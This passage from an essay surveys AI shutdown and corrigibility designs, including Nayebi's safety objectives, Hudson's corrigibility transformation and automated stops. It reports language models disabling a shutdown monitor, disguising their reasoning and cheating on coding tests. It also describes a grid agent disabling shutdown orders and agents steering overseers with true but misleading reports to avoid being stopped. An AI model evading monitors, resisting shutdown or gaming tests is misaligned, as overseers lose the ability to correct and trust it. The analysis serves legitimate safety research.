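(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned score)

The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how much score the agent would lose by failing to wait, by lying and by causing an avoidable impact. Suppose the weights are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 1, task values lie between −1 and 1, and the smallest impact the agent can register is 0.1. The margins are then 38, 78 and 2. To keep the probability of a violation below 1%, even a perfect planner would need a learned score that is never off by more than about 0.005, on a scale from −281 to 161.

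The abstract describes the tolerated error as a mean squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation. The difference matters for manipulation because a learned test for truthfulness could be almost perfect on average and still fail on the one misleading sentence the agent finds.

The extension to many decisions applies only in narrow cases. Its conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below one ninth, which means the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Its guarantee that the overseer benefits requires every step to have the highest possible task value and the learned score to contain no error.

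Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits the overseer assumes that she is vigilant. In an appendix example where she isn't, she approves everything, including an action worth −2 when stopping is worth −1. The agent waits for her decision, tells her the truth, receives her approval and takes the harmful action. It can't switch itself off instead, because that also counts as a violation. Thorstad, by contrast, doesn't require an AI to avoid causing shutdown requests, since encouraging one may be right when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

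Second, the measure of impact needs a baseline. In Nayebi's 2025 preprint, the agent compares its effects with a world that stays exactly as it is. This requires no model of humans, but it can penalize the agent for things other people do, such as a receptionist disconnecting the switch while the agent is waiting. In the version published in 2026, the baseline is what the people and machines around the agent would have done if it had done nothing. This removes the false penalty but requires predicting what those people would have done. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate this baseline.

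One proposed impact measure depends only on whether anyone could still shut the agent down, so it doesn't require predicting the overseer's choice. But if the agent talks the overseer out of a shutdown, the overseer can still reach the switch, so the measure doesn't detect this kind of persuasion.

Third, the agent may use a human model to choose what to tell the overseer. In Nayebi's proof, the agent picks from the true, low-impact messages that the safety objectives allow, choosing the one with the best expected task result given how the overseer is likely to respond. Suppose the records agent wrongly values continuing at +2 and stopping at 0. It can truthfully report that it has merged 900 records, after which the manager would let it continue 90% of the time, or that it has created 40 duplicates, after which she would let it continue 20% of the time. The first message has an expected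 value of 1.8 and the second 0.4, so the agent sends the first. Nayebi argues that the impact term blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but it might not block the first message if staff can undo the merge.

### Scoring actions as if the AI could refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a comparison that doesn't involve a predicted human decision. The method treats a shutdown as one kind of change to an AI's goal. It gives the AI the ability to refuse such changes at no cost, then scores each action by what the original goal would earn if the AI took that action and refused. The AI receives this score whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

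score = expected original reward if the AI refuses + δ if it accepts

The AI gets the score as soon as it chooses an action, and it considers only that score, so it has no stake in what happens later. Applied to the example by Soares and colleagues with a bonus of 0.1, the method gives:

| What the AI does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and refuses orders | 10 | 10 |
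| Does the task and accepts orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Persuades the programmers first and refuses orders | 9 | 9 |
| Persuades the programmers first and accepts orders | 8.1 | 9.1 |

An AI that loses nothing by refusing shutdown orders has no reason to spend effort preventing them. The bonus makes accepting an order better than refusing it. The AI gets the bonus for accepting an order, not for receiving one, so it also has no reason to provoke a shutdown.

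Hudson proves that the transformation works for nearly any goal and doesn't reduce performance before an order arrives. The original goal need not be good, so the method could help with an AI like Carey's, whose picture of human values has a reversed sign. The proof excludes goals that include keeping the AI's own goal unchanged, and it assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the AI is pursuing. People may break that assumption by treating an AI differently once they know it accepts orders, although Hudson expects that knowledge to make them more cooperative.

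In a simulated grid, an AI had to cross a tile that usually sent a shutdown order. Over 64 training runs, the transformed AI accepted a shutdown about 90% of the time, which is how often the tile sent one. No other version exceeded 10%. In 63% of runs, a version that couldn't refuse orders learned to press a button that disabled the orders.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models were given programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Models told only to pass the tests disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they knew they could. Models given the transformed goal did so 1% of the time, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks, but did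 so openly. The overseer was a program, so the results are better evidence about blocking shutdown and concealment than about persuading people.

The transformation discourages manipulation only if the AI has to give something up to do it. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage ways of preventing orders that require no sacrifice, and that an AI may also prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else. For example, a cheerful report may take no more effort to write than a plain one. If the cheerful report also gets staff to work faster, the transformed agent will prefer it, just as the indifferent agent did.

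The AI's prediction about refusing an order can also contain a human model. Suppose the AI expects the programmers to pull the plug half the time if it refuses. They give an order half the time, so doing the task and refusing orders is worth only 7.5 points. Persuading them first is worth 8.55, because they then give an order only 10% of the time. The AI would persuade them because of how it expects them to react to a refusal, even though it will never refuse.

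Hudson avoids this by assuming that the AI loses nothing by refusing an order, but only if the order comes through an approved channel. In the grid experiment, the intended behaviour includes disabling an unapproved source of shutdowns. If a designer forgets to approve the power cable as a shutdown channel, the AI could have a reason to protect the cable.

Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. If the designer wants the AI to keep its overseer informed, that goal has to reward doing so, and someone has to decide what the overseer needs to know.

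### Better human models, weaker reliance or none

The case for better human models is that none of the other designs measures whether the AI has changed the overseer's mind. Neither indifference nor the corrigibility transformation accounts for influence that is a side effect of something useful, or gives the AI a reason to report a fault. A good enough human model could catch both problems. But an AI will tend to find the model's remaining errors, and under a strict requirement, a small error can lead to complete permission or a complete ban.

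Nayebi's design relies less on models of human decision-making. The agent waits without needing to predict the overseer's decisions, but the benefit of waiting still depends on them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also reduces this reliance, because it studies when to use limited human oversight without trying to learn the overseer's values. That makes its task easier, but someone still has to judge whether the overseer's attention helps once the AI has it.

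Other researchers want the AI to accept shutdown without any estimate of what the overseer values. Clark describes philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an AI with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and that the AI treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. Clark also discusses Paul Christiano's argument that training can make deference stable, because an AI that roughly accepts correction will help people correct what remains wrong. Clark thinks no result yet shows whether training tends to produce such an AI or one that protects its goals.

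Designs that don't predict the overseer's decision work better against blocking the switch, refusing orders and persuasion that takes effort, because a wrong human model can't weaken them much. They give poor protection against reports that look helpful but happen to mislead. A designer using one would still need to find out whether the overseer notices faults and acts on them.

Shutdown drills, with obvious faults planted in dummy files, may be an easier way than prediction to find out whether the manager is alert. She would have to pass 59 drills in a row before the designer could be 95% confident that she catches at least 95% of these faults. At one drill a week, that would take more than a year, though the drills would also give her a reason to keep looking at the log. No number of drills could show that she is perfectly vigilant, as Carey and Everitt's theorem requires.

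Some ways of stopping an agent don't need an alert person. *The Law of Stop* criticizes the EU's oversight rules for relying on a human where the human is the weakest part of the system, and for ignoring stops that involve no human. A separate program could halt the records agent whenever the log lists more than ten duplicates, and the agent couldn't use persuasion to prevent it. The manager would still have to catch faults that the program's designers didn't anticipate.
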